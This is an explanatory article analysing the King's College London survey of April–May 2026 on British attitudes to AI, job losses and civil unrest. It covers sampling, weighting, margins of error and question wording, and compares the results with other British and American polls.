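# The King's College London survey of May 2026 on AI, jobs and civil unrest in Britain

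## Who was surveyed, and how to read the numbers

The King's survey is a set of four linked opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) and work in Britain. Opinium, a London research company, ran the polls from 16 to 29 April 2026 for the Policy Institute and the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both at King's College London. The university published the first findings on 19 May 2026, at the start of a two-day conference, the King's AI Summit: Workforce Futures.

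King's College London published the findings in a report and a news release on the same day. The report, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), is a slide document with the question wordings and the full results. Bobby Duffy, Elena Simperl and Eliel Cohen wrote it. Duffy directs the Policy Institute, where Cohen is a research fellow, and Simperl, a computer scientist, co-directs the AI institute. The release, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), summarises the findings, and journalists based most of the press coverage on it.

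The debate over AI and jobs picked up after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a program that can draft letters, summarise documents and write code, much of which is junior office work. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI might eliminate half of junior office jobs within five years, and respondents to the King's survey were asked about that forecast. In a question about people's own use of AI, Opinium gave ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini as examples. Most of the other questions refer only to "artificial intelligence (AI)", so respondents had to decide for themselves what the term covered.

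Among the public, 69% worry about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, 57% think AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, 56% think Amodei's forecast is likely to come true, and 22% expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest. But 55% of workers are not worried that AI will replace them. The headlines round the 57% to "six in ten" and the 22% to "one in five".

### The four samples

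| Group | Respondents | Coverage | Dates (April 2026) | Traits used for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 2,000 people aged 16 and over | UK | 16–22 | Age, gender, education, region, ethnicity, work status, 2024 vote, EU referendum vote, political attention |
| Young people | 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 | Great Britain | 16–27 | Age, gender, region, ethnicity, work status, education |
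| Students | 1,000 university students | Great Britain | 16–29 | Gender, age, course level |
| Employers | 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with 11 or more employees | UK | 20–29 | None listed; Opinium aimed for a spread of business size, sector and region |

Workers are the 1,215 people in the public sample who had a job, about three in five of the total, rather than a fifth sample. Because the figures for "the public" include them, a small gap between "workers" and "the public" means a larger one between workers and everybody else.

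Great Britain is the United Kingdom without Northern Ireland. Pollsters often leave Northern Ireland out because its party politics are different, and the British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling* treats this as harmless as long as everyone knows about it. The omission hardly matters here because Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population. That would be about 55 people in a sample of 2,000, and their opinions would have to be very unusual to move a national figure by even one point.

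The employer results are harder to interpret. Each respondent is a senior manager or above, answering for a whole organisation. Only 110 of the 506 came from firms with fewer than 50 staff, although small firms far outnumber large ones. "37% of employers" therefore means 37% of these decision-makers, not 37% of British firms or of the jobs in them.

### How Opinium finds its respondents

Neither the report nor the release explains how Opinium reached people. Opinium normally uses an online panel, a standing list of people who have agreed to take surveys. Opinium's *Panellist Portal* invites anyone interested to join and earn rewards, and Opinium's *Take Surveys*, an older page, put the membership at more than 40,000. According to the British Polling Council, the association of Britain's polling companies, new panel members usually give a lot of detail about themselves, which the company uses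 to pick a sample that resembles the population and invite it to a particular poll. The Council thinks this selection matters, and a poll on a newspaper's website, which anyone can answer, has no such safeguard.

Panel members are volunteers who choose to join and then choose whether to open each invitation. According to Callegaro and Villar, most online panels grew through methods such as banner advertisements and direct enrolment. *Anger and confrontation during the COVID-19 pandemic* shows how few people take up an invitation. It reports a survey that other King's researchers designed in July 2020, for which the polling company Ipsos MORI sent a link to about 40,000 members of its panel. Some 89% never opened it, 17% of those who opened it didn't finish, and the final sample was 2,237 people, or about one in eighteen of those invited. The researchers called this typical for the method.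 King's has not given equivalent figures for the 2026 survey.

This matters because people who join online panels and reply to surveys differ from people who don't on at least one trait, their attention to politics. Opinium's *UK* (2022), a note on changes to its methods, compared online panels with the British Election Study, a face-to-face academic survey. On a scale of attention to politics from 0 to 10, 40% of online panellists put themselves at 8 or above, compared with 20% of people interviewed in person.

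For a survey about AI, a difference in familiarity with technology would matter more, since everyone on an online panel is comfortable doing things online. If panellists use AI more than the public does, the survey's figures for AI use are too high. The effect on worry is harder to guess, because students, who use AI far more than workers, are both more positive about it than the public (47% think it good for the UK, against 28%) and more likely to expect unrest.

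### Weighting

Opinium weights its sample to match the population on chosen traits, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For a single trait, the weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Political attention makes a good example because Opinium has published both figures in the ratio. If 2,000 panellists had the attention levels that Opinium found online, with its figures rescaled so that each column adds up to 100%, about 44% of them would be highly attentive, against 20% of the population. Each highly attentive person should therefore count as 0.45 of a respondent. People with middling attention would be 43% of the sample and 61% of the population, which gives a weight of 1.40. The least attentive would get a weight of 1.57. In practice, Opinium also looks for more inattentive people when it draws the sample, so less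 weighting is needed.

When the company weights by several traits, it has to find weights that meet all the targets at once. Opinium (2024) listed its standard set of traits, which is nearly the same as the set used for the public in the King's survey, and took most of its targets from official statistics. In *How we conducted our 2019 general election polling* (2019), Opinium estimated that a sample of 2,000 can match the public exactly on perhaps 10 measures, if they are the right ones, but not on 20. Some traits are also recorded unreliably. Roughly one voter in ten misremembered a vote cast two years earlier, though memories of the EU referendum were much better.

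The larger weakness is that weighting assumes the inattentive people who answered think like the inattentive people who did not, and likewise for every other group. Nobody can check this using the survey alone. The choice of method also matters. When Opinium changed its procedures in 2022, a Labour lead that would have been 10 points became a lead of 3, though the company insisted that Labour had not lost ground. Most of that shift came from how Opinium treated undecided voters, a problem specific to election polls, but it shows how much decisions made after the interviews can change a published percentage.

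The protection against an unrepresentative sample is also uneven across the four samples. The public sample was controlled for nine traits, but the student sample only for gender, age and course level. Those three checks would not reveal whether it had too many computer scientists or too few students from Scotland. The finding that 34% of students expect unrest, one of the most striking in the survey, comes from this less closely controlled sample.

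### The margin of error

A sample drawn by chance will differ a little from the population, and from the next sample. The margin of error is the usual measure of how much. For a percentage written as a fraction *p*, from a sample of *n* people, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. A range extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result includes the true figure in 95 samples out of 100.

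For the 22% of the public who expect unrest, p(1 − p) is 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.1716. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0093, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.018. The margin is therefore about ±1.8 points, a range from roughly 20% to 24%. It is ±2.9 points for 34% of the 1,000 students and ±4.4 points for 50% of the 506 employers. Because *n* is under a square root, a pollster must interview four times as many people to halve the margin.

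A comparison between two separate samples includes the uncertainty of both. The combined margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is about 3.5 points for the public and students on unrest. The gap between them is 12 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. Small subgroups have much wider margins. One chart in the report shows workers aged 65 and over, of whom there were 66, and a result of 50% among them would have a margin of ±12 points. Some of the employer size bands have fewer than 100 respondents, and their margins are nearly as wide.

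All these figures are too small, because the formula treats every respondent as counting equally. If some count for 1.57 and others for 0.45, the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish turns this into an effective sample size: add up the weights, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared weights. For the political attention example, 2,000 respondents are worth about 1,610, and the margin on 22% grows from ±1.8 to ±2.0 points. That is with a single trait, and weights for nine would usually vary more. King's has not published the effective size. If it were two-thirds of the nominal one, the public's margin would be ±2.2 and the students' ±3.6; if it were half, the public's would be ±2.6. (The approximation can overstate the loss where the weighting traits are good predictors of the answer.)

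More fundamentally, the formula is meant for random samples, and a panel of volunteers is not one. NatCen, a social research organisation that recruits its own panel through randomly sampled surveys, argues that researchers need random selection to apply confidence intervals properly. The British Polling Council accepts the technical point but adds that quota samples have historically shown errors of about the same size. The margin is therefore still useful as a rough guide to chance error. It does not account for bias, which pushes every result the same way and does not shrink as the sample grows, so ±1.8 can reasonably be read as a minimum.

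### Forced choices, "if" questions and "don't know"

Several of the best-known results come from forced-choice questions, in which people pick whichever of a few fixed statements is closest to their view. This gives clear percentages, but people whose opinion falls between the statements can't express it, and a statement can combine claims that a person might prefer to judge separately.

The survey's questions about education show how much a question's format can affect the results. When asked to choose between pieces of career advice for young people, 54% of the public said they should prioritise vocational and technical careers, as better protection from AI, and 19% said university and graduate careers. But when Opinium asked the same people whether they agreed that university is still the best route to a successful career despite AI, 34% agreed and 26% disagreed. The wordings also differ,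 so the format is not the only cause, but a reader who saw only one of these results would get the wrong idea of the other.

Other questions are conditional. Opinium asked what the economic consequences would be if AI leads to widespread job losses, and 50% of the public chose "worse than a normal recession". Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of such losses could give that answer, because the question is about how bad the consequences would be, not how likely the losses are. The opening lines of the release omit the condition and state that half the public think AI's impact will be worse than a normal recession.

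The share of the public who answered "don't know" was 11% on worry about job losses, 26% on whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and 31% on unrest. Among students and employers the shares were mostly much lower. This distorts comparisons, because a group with many undecided members will score low on every definite answer. For example, the survey compares the 30% of the British public who agree that AI will lead to more efficient use of natural resources with 40% of Americans in an Ipsos poll of January 2026. But 33% of the British answered "don't know", compared with 16% of the Americans. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are about 44% and 48%, which reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to about 4.

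The percentages are worth calculating both with and without the undecided. Leaving them out isn't necessarily better, because "don't know" may be the most honest answer to a question about the economy in five years' time.

### Rounding, and the differences between the report and the release

Many of the published figures combine two answers, such as "very worried" and "somewhat worried". Duffy and his co-authors round the percentage for each answer to a whole number before adding them. They note that the result may differ by 1 or 2 points from a total calculated from the unrounded data.

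Rounding probably explains a small discrepancy in the figures for employers' worry about the economic impact of job losses. In the report, 22% of employers are very worried and 41% somewhat worried, which adds up to 63%. The release gives the total as 64% in one place and 63% in another. If the true values were, say, 22.4% and 41.4%, their sum would be 63.8%, which rounds to 64%, but adding the rounded values would give 63%. The two documents also differ on the share of employers who are optimistic about whether AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, which is 49% in the report and 48% in the release.

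Where the two documents differ, the report is more reliable because its charts show the question and every answer. One difference is much too large to be rounding. According to the release, 49% of the public and 67% of employers say young people should prioritise vocational careers over university, but the charts show 54% and 52% for that question. The 49% and 67% are the results for a milder question, whether alternatives to university "may be more effective" as preparation for work shaped by AI, and the two seem to have been mixed up.

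The report also contains small errors, usually in the commentary beside a chart, and the chart is more reliable where the two differ. For example, the commentary on general attitudes to AI states that a quarter to a third of people answered "don't know", but the chart shows that they chose "neither agree nor disagree". The release describes this answer correctly.

Full data tables would settle such cases and give the order of the questions and the results for groups that the slides leave out. As a member of the British Polling Council, Opinium has to make tables available. Under the council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, members should put them on their websites within two working days or supply them on request. Opinium's *Baseline Polling* (2023), a report for a Northern Ireland public body, lists question order among the details Opinium must release when asked. Opinium's *Political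 Polling* page has no entry for the King's survey among its listings from January to early August 2026. The tables may be published elsewhere or available on request.

### A first wave

King's describes the project as a tracker, a survey it will repeat with the same questions. Duffy calls the first wave a "baseline study", and Simperl's conference slides from June, *More fear than hope* (2026), also present it as a baseline. One wave cannot show whether worry about AI is rising or falling. In April 2026, 32% of the public thought AI was mainly replacing workers at that time, and 47% thought it would be in five years' time, but the second number is a forecast, so the difference between them does not show that worry has grown.

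A second wave of the survey does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In June, King's College London's page for its AI and workforce programme featured only the May findings. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published on 10 July, presents a separate study by the university's Digital Futures Institute and Responsible AI UK, though it could be mistaken for a follow-up. When a second wave does arrive, small changes will mean little, because two samples of 2,000 can differ by chance by about 2.6 points on a figure of 22%, and by more after weighting. A rise from 22% to 24% in the share expecting unrest, for example, would not be evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

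## Seven in ten worry about the economic impact of AI job losses

Opinium asked people how worried they were, if at all, about various impacts of AI, including "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI". Among the public, 28% were "very worried" and 41% "somewhat worried", which gives the 69% in the headline. Another 16% were not very worried, 4% were not at all worried and 11% didn't know. King's College London published the same breakdown for the other groups.

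| Group | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Not very worried | Not at all worried | Don't know | Worried, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 28% | 41% | 16% | 4% | 11% | 78% |
| Young people | 28% | 41% | 15% | 7% | 8% | 76% |
| Workers | 28% | 41% | 18% | 5% | 8% | 75% |
| Students | 30% | 38% | 18% | 9% | 4% | 72% |
| Employers | 22% | 41% | 26% | 8% | 3% | 65% |

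Duffy and his co-authors describe the worry as even across workers, young people and students, and the overall percentages for these groups are similar. Some differences appear when undecided respondents are excluded, and the gap between the public and employers roughly doubles, from 6 points to about 13. In the release, King's College London calls concern among employers "just as strong" as among workers, which overstates the similarity. Employers are 6 points lower, and chance could produce a gap of about 5 between samples of 1,215 and 506. Employers are probably a little less worried than workers, though most are still worried.

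Among both workers and the public as a whole, 69% are worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, so the share among people without a job must be close to 69% too. Many of them are pensioners, who are presumably worried about the country or their families. When Opinium asked workers about their own jobs, only 38% were worried.

### Worry is not a forecast

The question is worded as if AI will cause job losses, so people have to accept that premise to answer it. Opinium didn't specify how many jobs would be lost or when, and respondents had to decide whether "economic impact" meant the impact on the national economy or on their own household. Someone who thinks mass redundancies are unlikely but would be ruinous could reasonably answer "somewhat worried", and so could someone who is certain that AI will eliminate a modest number of jobs.

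Many people worry about the economic impact of AI job losses without expecting AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates. Among the public, 69% are worried and 57% think AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, so at least 12% are worried but did not choose that statement. Among employers, 63% are worried and 37% chose it, so the same is true of at least 26%. Another 49% of employers think AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, so at least 12% of employers hold that view and are still worried.

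Among employers, 69% are excited about new job opportunities from AI, so at least 32% of employers are both excited about new jobs and worried about lost ones. The same is true of at least 24% of students.

The release opens by stating that seven in ten are worried about "the economic impacts of AI", which is broader than the question because it leaves out job losses. The 69% could include people who expect AI to make Britain richer overall but worry about what redundancies would do to particular towns or trades.

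### Job losses among other worries about AI

Seven in ten is a high figure, but this is usual when a survey asks people how concerned they are about a possible problem. In December 2025 the research company Verian asked 1,427 adults in Great Britain how concerned or unconcerned they were about several possible problems with AI. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) reports that 75% were very or fairly concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, 72% about AI replacing human judgment in critical decisions, 61% about the accuracy of its results and 54% about whether its recommendations were fair. Verian included the 10% who had never heard of any AI tool in the total, and the percentages would be a little higher without them.

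Verian also offered a middle answer, "neither concerned nor unconcerned", which between 8% and 23% of people chose, depending on the problem. The King's question had no middle answer, so anyone with only mild feelings about job losses had to choose "somewhat" worried, "not very" worried or "don't know". A middle option would probably have lowered the 69%.

Most people will express concern about almost any harm that a pollster names, so the ranking of job losses against other harms is more informative. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote to randomly selected addresses and obtained usable answers from 30,698 UK adults, online or on paper (DSIT, 2026). From a list of risks, 63% picked job losses. More picked inaccurate information (74%) and privacy and security (69%), and about as many picked false or misleading information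 (64%) and deliberately misleading images or videos (62%). Only 3% had no concerns.

DSIT's 63% is also the best outside check on the King's figure. DSIT did not use panel volunteers, sent paper forms to many older and poorer households, and got responses from 15 times as many people as Opinium. It also found a clear majority concerned about jobs, so the King's result is unlikely to be due to who joins online panels. The check is loose, because people can pick a risk from a list without being worried about it, and only about one in five adults at DSIT's addresses replied.

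### General attitudes to AI

Worry about jobs sits within a broader dislike of AI. Opinium asked the public how far they agreed with seven general statements. (The figures for "don't know" in this table are what remains after subtracting the other answers.)

| Statement | Agree | Neither agree nor disagree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would rather avoid technologies based on AI | 48% | 26% | 22% | 4% |
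| I will use AI in the future | 43% | 25% | 26% | 6% |
| AI has more disadvantages than advantages | 41% | 33% | 19% | 7% |
| I am afraid of AI | 41% | 28% | 28% | 3% |
| AI is positive for the UK | 28% | 34% | 32% | 6% |
| AI will improve my life | 27% | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| AI is positive for humanity | 24% | 31% | 39% | 6% |

More people are negative than positive on every statement except the one about using AI. But few feel strongly. Only 14% strongly agree that they are afraid of AI, and the most common strong feeling, the wish to avoid it, is held by 22%.

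Between a quarter and a third of people gave the middle answer to each statement, which the report's commentary mislabels "don't know". Somebody who chose the middle answer may have concluded that AI does about as much good as harm, which is different from having no opinion. Simperl presented these results in June under a heading that described many people as "still making up their minds", and the release describes opinion as "highly unsettled".

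Another survey from the same month suggests that many of these people have made up their minds. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked 3,510 adults in Great Britain to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. It found that 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal, 38% saw more risks, 13% saw more benefits and only 5% didn't know. Balanced views seem to be common, though some people no doubt choose "equal" to avoid thinking about the question. DSIT found something similar when it asked adults to rate AI's impact on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), with 58% giving a score between 4 and 7.

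In the survey, 48% would rather avoid AI and 43% expect to use it. The release explains this apparent contradiction as pragmatism, with sceptics using AI anyway. That may well be right, but the two percentages cannot prove it, because they add up to 91% and the two groups need not overlap.

Better evidence comes from the separate King's study published in July, for which the pollster Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. King's College London reported that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who are positive about it. Their most common reason was privacy and security (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%). 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. So some people who say "I will use AI in the future" are probably expressing resignation more than approval.

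In the release, Simperl said the British public "want these tools, they want more of them". This is hard to reconcile with a sample in which people who would rather avoid AI outnumber those who disagree by more than two to one. Simperl's description fits students better, especially male students.

### Women and men

| Share who agree that | Women | Men | Female students | Male students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
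| AI is positive for humanity | 18% | 30% | 38% | 52% |
| AI is positive for the UK | 23% | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| AI will improve my life | 22% | 32% | 40% | 57% |

The differences between women and men are too large to be due to chance, but men in general are not enthusiastic about AI. More men disagree (35%) than agree that it is positive for humanity, and 44% of women disagree. Men are more likely to agree than disagree only when asked whether AI is positive for the UK, by 33% to 29%.

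The gap between students and the general public is even larger than the gap between men and women. Female students are 20 points more positive about AI's effect on humanity than women in general, and male students are 22 points more positive than men in general. Female students are therefore more likely to think well of AI than men in the public sample. Age probably explains much of the gap between students and the public. ONS found that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 thought AI would benefit them, against 16% of those aged 70 and over, although the share who saw more risks than benefits did not differ by age.

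According to the report's commentary and the release, 39% of female students called AI positive for humanity and 38% called it positive for the UK, but the chart reverses these figures. Simperl's slides contain a larger slip, stating that six in ten male students called AI positive for humanity. The correct figure is 52%, and six in ten matches their answer about the UK (58%).

Men may be more positive mainly because they expect to gain more, rather than because they fear less. ONS found that 41% of men and 31% of women thought AI would benefit them. More men than women expected it to increase their income (10% against 4%) or improve their job prospects (11% against 7%), but men and women were equally likely to name each negative impact on ONS's list. Verian's results fit this explanation less well. It found that 45% of women and 34% of men were very concerned about AI replacing human judgment,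 though the gap narrows to 74% against 69% when those who were "fairly concerned" are included.

The report does not break down answers to the question about job losses by sex, but it does so for parents' feelings about how AI might affect their children's careers. Of 746 parents with children under 30, half were worried and 15% were excited. Mothers were more likely than fathers to be worried (56% against 43%) and less likely to be excited (9% against 22%). Fathers were more likely than mothers to have encouraged a child to learn to use AI tools (39% against 23%).

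### Whether worry is growing

The King's survey has no earlier wave to compare with, but several other organisations, including the ONS, have asked the British public the same questions more than once. The Deltapoll survey repeated a question from October 2023. The polling company Ipsos has two relevant series. One is its Global Trends survey, in which people respond to the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives". Ipsos (2026) previewed the British results on 11 September 2026. The other is a survey of 32 countries about products and services that use AI, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* covers Britain's part in it.

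| Survey | Answer | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (November 2023), 25% (August 2024) | 38% |
| ONS | Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% (November 2023), 20% (August 2025) | 27% |
| King's College London, by Deltapoll | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% |
| Ipsos, Global Trends | Fear technological progress is destroying our lives | 55% (2025) | 62% |
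| Ipsos, Global Trends | AI has a positive impact on the world | 42% (2025) | 35% |
| Ipsos, 32 countries | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% |
| Ipsos, 32 countries | AI products make them excited | 37% (2025) | 29% |

All of these measures have become more negative. The ONS series is the most convincing, because ONS selects people at random from those who took part in its earlier surveys, and a rise of 13 points is far larger than chance would explain in a sample of 3,510. ONS added self-driving vehicles to the definition of AI it gives respondents in late 2024 and reworded the opening in August 2025. These edits might account for a little of the change, but the definition has stayed the same since then, and the share who disagree that AI will benefit them still rose by 7 points.

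The rise of 4 points in the Deltapoll survey is much weaker evidence, since chance alone could account for 3 of them or more.

In ONS's figures, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them fell from 47% to 37% between November 2023 and June 2026. The share who agreed barely moved (38% to 36%), while the share who disagreed nearly doubled. If many people in the middle were still making up their minds, those who did seem mostly to have decided against AI. In Ipsos's polling over the past year, by contrast, the positive group shrank by about as much as the negative group grew.

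The 62% in Ipsos's Global Trends is the highest since Ipsos first asked the question in 1997. It is the same across age groups and slightly lower among people with higher incomes or more education. However, the question is about technology in general, and fear on this measure has doubled since 2013. It had already reached 55% by 2025, so most of the increase came before the past year's news about AI.

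The Ipsos question about AI's impact on the world is closer to what Opinium asked. Ipsos found 35% positive and 49% negative, compared with 24% and 39% in the King's survey on whether AI is positive for humanity. The results differ mainly because fewer people in the Ipsos survey gave a neutral answer or none. Among those who took a side, 42% were positive in the Ipsos survey and 38% in the King's survey.

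YouGov also reported a rise in worry. Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in September 2026, in a week of public warnings about the technology's risks, and such headlines can raise worry temporarily. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, identified privacy and trust as particular concerns and found that half of Britons nonetheless used AI every week. An earlier YouGov survey, in December 2025, found 75% concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That is higher than the King's 69%, but the King's figure measures worry about the economy, so the two do not form a trend.

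DSIT's survey cannot show a trend yet either, because 2025/26 was its first year. NatCen's long-running British Social Attitudes survey provides no comparison for 2026. Its chapter *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how people's political outlook shapes their attitudes to AI and its regulation, not their worry about the economy. NatCen's podcast page *Attitudes to... AI*, from September 2026, still links to that chapter for the survey's findings on AI.

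None of the series in the table measures worry about job losses. The closest is an ONS figure for adults who say employment is an important issue facing the UK, which reached 54% in June 2026, up from 41% a year earlier and 31% in June 2024. *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, a comment from the Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, describes these people as "worried about employment". But ONS had asked them to pick important issues from a list, without mentioning AI, and employment came sixth, behind the cost of living, the NHS, the economy, crime and immigration. A weak job market alone could have raised the figure. The Work Foundation found that one in eight employers had made redundancies in the past year, and it called the evidence on whether AI is currently driving unemployment inconclusive.

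## Six in ten expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates

Opinium asked people which of two statements, if either, was closest to their view. The first was "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment". The second was that AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, "as new industries and roles emerge". Among the public, 57% chose the first, 17% chose the second and 26% didn't know.

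| Group | Far more jobs eliminated | As many or more created | Don't know | Far more eliminated, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 57% | 17% | 26% | 77% |
| Young people | 56% | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| Students | 55% | 33% | 12% | 63% |
| Workers | 54% | 21% | 25% | 72% |
| Employers | 37% | 49% | 14% | 43% |

The margin of error on the 57% is about ±2.2 points, so chance alone would not explain the majority, even with a generous allowance for weighting. Employers are the only group that leans towards expecting AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

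Students are about as likely as the public to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but they are twice as likely to be hopeful, and fewer are undecided. The figures for workers imply that people without a job are more pessimistic than people with one. About 62% of those without a job must expect a net loss of jobs, and only about one in nine must be hopeful.

### No answer for a modest loss

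Neither statement describes the view of someone who expects a small net loss of jobs. If AI eliminated 1.1 million British jobs and created 1 million, it would not have eliminated "far more" than it created. Nor would the loss of 100,000 jobs cause widespread unemployment, since it equals about a third of 1% of the 30.2 million employees on UK payrolls. The statements also don't fit someone who expects a large loss of jobs but thinks shorter hours and early retirement will absorb it.

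People with such opinions had to choose the statement they thought less wrong, or answer "don't know". The results don't show how many there were or how they answered. If most of them picked the first statement, fewer than 57% of the public really expect mass unemployment. If most picked the second or said they didn't know, more than 57% expect some net loss. The release's headline, that six in ten think AI "will eliminate more jobs than it creates", leaves out "far" and the unemployment, so it is milder than the statement people chose.

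The question also didn't specify a time frame or a country, so a respondent could have been thinking of Britain in 2028 or the whole world in 2060.

Responses were less lopsided when Opinium asked the same people whether they agreed that the jobs and opportunities AI creates will "make up for the jobs that are lost". Among the public, 28% agreed, 48% disagreed and 24% didn't know. The hopeful share was 11 points higher than in the forced choice. Some of the difference may be because people tend to agree with statements put to them, and because "opportunities" is broader than "jobs".

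Students' answers show how unsettled these opinions can be. On this question, 51% agreed that new jobs will make up for the lost ones, but 55% had chosen the statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates. These add up to 106%, so at least about one student in twenty agreed with both statements.

People were more consistent about what companies will do with the money AI saves them. Most of the public (59%) expect companies to invest it in more AI, leading to further job losses, while 15% expect them to hire people in new roles. The usual economic case for optimism depends on what happens to those savings. If a firm can do the same work more cheaply, it can cut its prices, expand or start selling something new, and any of these can create jobs. Most people don't expect this, though the question didn't include a third possibility, that customers or shareholders get the money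 and spend it elsewhere.

### Britain and the United States

The statement about making up for lost jobs came from an American poll. Ipsos put it to 1,085 US adults in January 2026, and 35% agreed, compared with 28% of the British public in April. More Americans also disagreed (53%, compared with 48% in Britain), because fewer were undecided (12%, compared with 24%).

There is little sign that the British are unusually gloomy about jobs. Among people who gave an opinion, 40% of Americans and 37% of the British expected new jobs to make up for the old ones. With samples of these sizes, the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Americans hold their views more firmly, and 24% strongly disagreed, compared with 16% in Britain.

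### "Worse than a normal recession"

Opinium asked how the economic consequences would compare with those of an ordinary recession "if artificial intelligence (AI) leads to widespread job losses". Half the public (50%) said they would be worse, 15% said similar and 10% said better, while 25% didn't know. Students were the most likely to say worse (56%).

Each answer included a reason. Respondents could say the consequences would be worse because AI "would keep improving and taking more jobs before workers could recover", or better because it would create economic opportunities at the same time. The first reason is a serious argument. Someone who loses a job in a recession can usually wait for similar work to return or retrain, but neither helps much if AI takes the next job too. Still, some people may expect a bad outcome for another reason, such as falling tax revenue, and their answers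 can't be told apart from the rest.

The release dropped the "if". But to believe that AI's impact *will be* worse than a normal recession, a person has to expect both widespread job losses and more damage from them than from a recession. The 57% is the closest measure of the first belief, and the 50% measures the second. Since 57 and 50 add up to 107, between 7% and 50% of the public gave both answers. The share is probably towards the top of that range, because people who are pessimistic on one question tend to be pessimistic on the other. But King's College London presented "half", the highest possible figure, as the finding.

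### The World Economic Forum's 170 million jobs

Opinium also asked about a more hopeful forecast, that within five years AI "will eliminate around 90 million existing jobs around the world" but create nearly double that number. Among the public, 25% thought this likely, 47% thought it unlikely and 28% didn't know. Among students, 50% thought it likely and 42% unlikely.

The slides attribute this forecast to the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, and say that AI will displace around 90 million jobs and create 170 million by 2030. This is a mistake, because *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) gives 92 million and 170 million as the combined totals for all the trends the Forum studied, including climate policy, ageing populations, trade restrictions and the cost of living. The Forum also gives separate estimates for single trends.

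| Cause of change, 2025–2030 | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends together | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
| Wider digital access | 19 million | 9 million | +10 million |
| AI and information processing | 11 million | 9 million | +2 million |
| Ageing and shrinking working-age populations | 11 million | 7 million | +4 million |
| Slower economic growth | 2 million | 3 million | −1 million |
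| AI, as the King's question put it | Nearly 180 million | About 90 million | Nearly +90 million |

The numbers in the question were therefore ten times the Forum's figure for jobs displaced by AI and about sixteen times its figure for jobs created by AI. For AI alone, the Forum expects about 12 new jobs for every 10 lost, whereas the question implied nearly 20. Much of the growth in the Forum's total has little to do with AI. The biggest increase in any occupation is 35 million more farmworkers, which the Forum attributes mainly to the green transition.

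The 47% who found the forecast unlikely were therefore rejecting something the Forum had not predicted. Their answer is also hard to read as pessimism, because people could have given it if they doubted that AI would create so many jobs, that it would destroy so many, or that it would have much effect at all within five years.

The Forum's own numbers for AI also need caution. It asked employers which roles they expected to grow or shrink in their organisations and why, then scaled up the answers with international employment statistics. The data cover 1.18 billion workers, but the Forum warns against treating them as comprehensive. The Forum published its report in January 2025, so the employers had seen AI only up to 2024. Employers in the King's survey are also much more hopeful about jobs than the public, so a forecast based on employers' answers may well be optimistic.

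### Exposure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could "perform or enhance". When Opinium asked the public to guess this percentage, the median guess was 35%. The slides call the IMF's estimate "reality" and conclude that the public significantly underestimate AI's potential impact.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) explains how the IMF made its estimate. Researchers judge how closely existing uses of AI match the human abilities that each occupation needs. They then weight each ability by its importance and complexity in that occupation to give the occupation an exposure score. A high score means that AI is relevant to much of the work, but not that any employer has bought the software or that the software does the job well.

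The IMF then divides the exposed occupations into two groups by "complementarity", or how likely AI is to help the worker rather than replace them. The criteria include responsibility for other people, how critical the decisions are and what happens if they are wrong. A doctor and a data-entry clerk may both do tasks that AI can handle, but a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, and many patients will want a person in charge.

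| | Exposed, AI more likely to help | Exposed, AI more likely to replace | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| US | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

On the IMF's measure, 67% of British workers are in jobs exposed to AI, against an average of 58% in advanced economies. The share in jobs that AI is more likely to replace is 32% in both, so the whole difference is in the first column, jobs that AI is more likely to complement. The usual claim that the UK is especially exposed to AI is therefore correct, but the extra exposure is mildly good news.

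The table also makes the public's guess look more reasonable. Anyone who took the question to mean "how many jobs could AI take over?" and answered 35% was very close to the IMF's 32%. Most people have presumably never seen the IMF's estimate, and being asked to guess a number in a survey about job losses may well have led them to think of jobs AI could replace.

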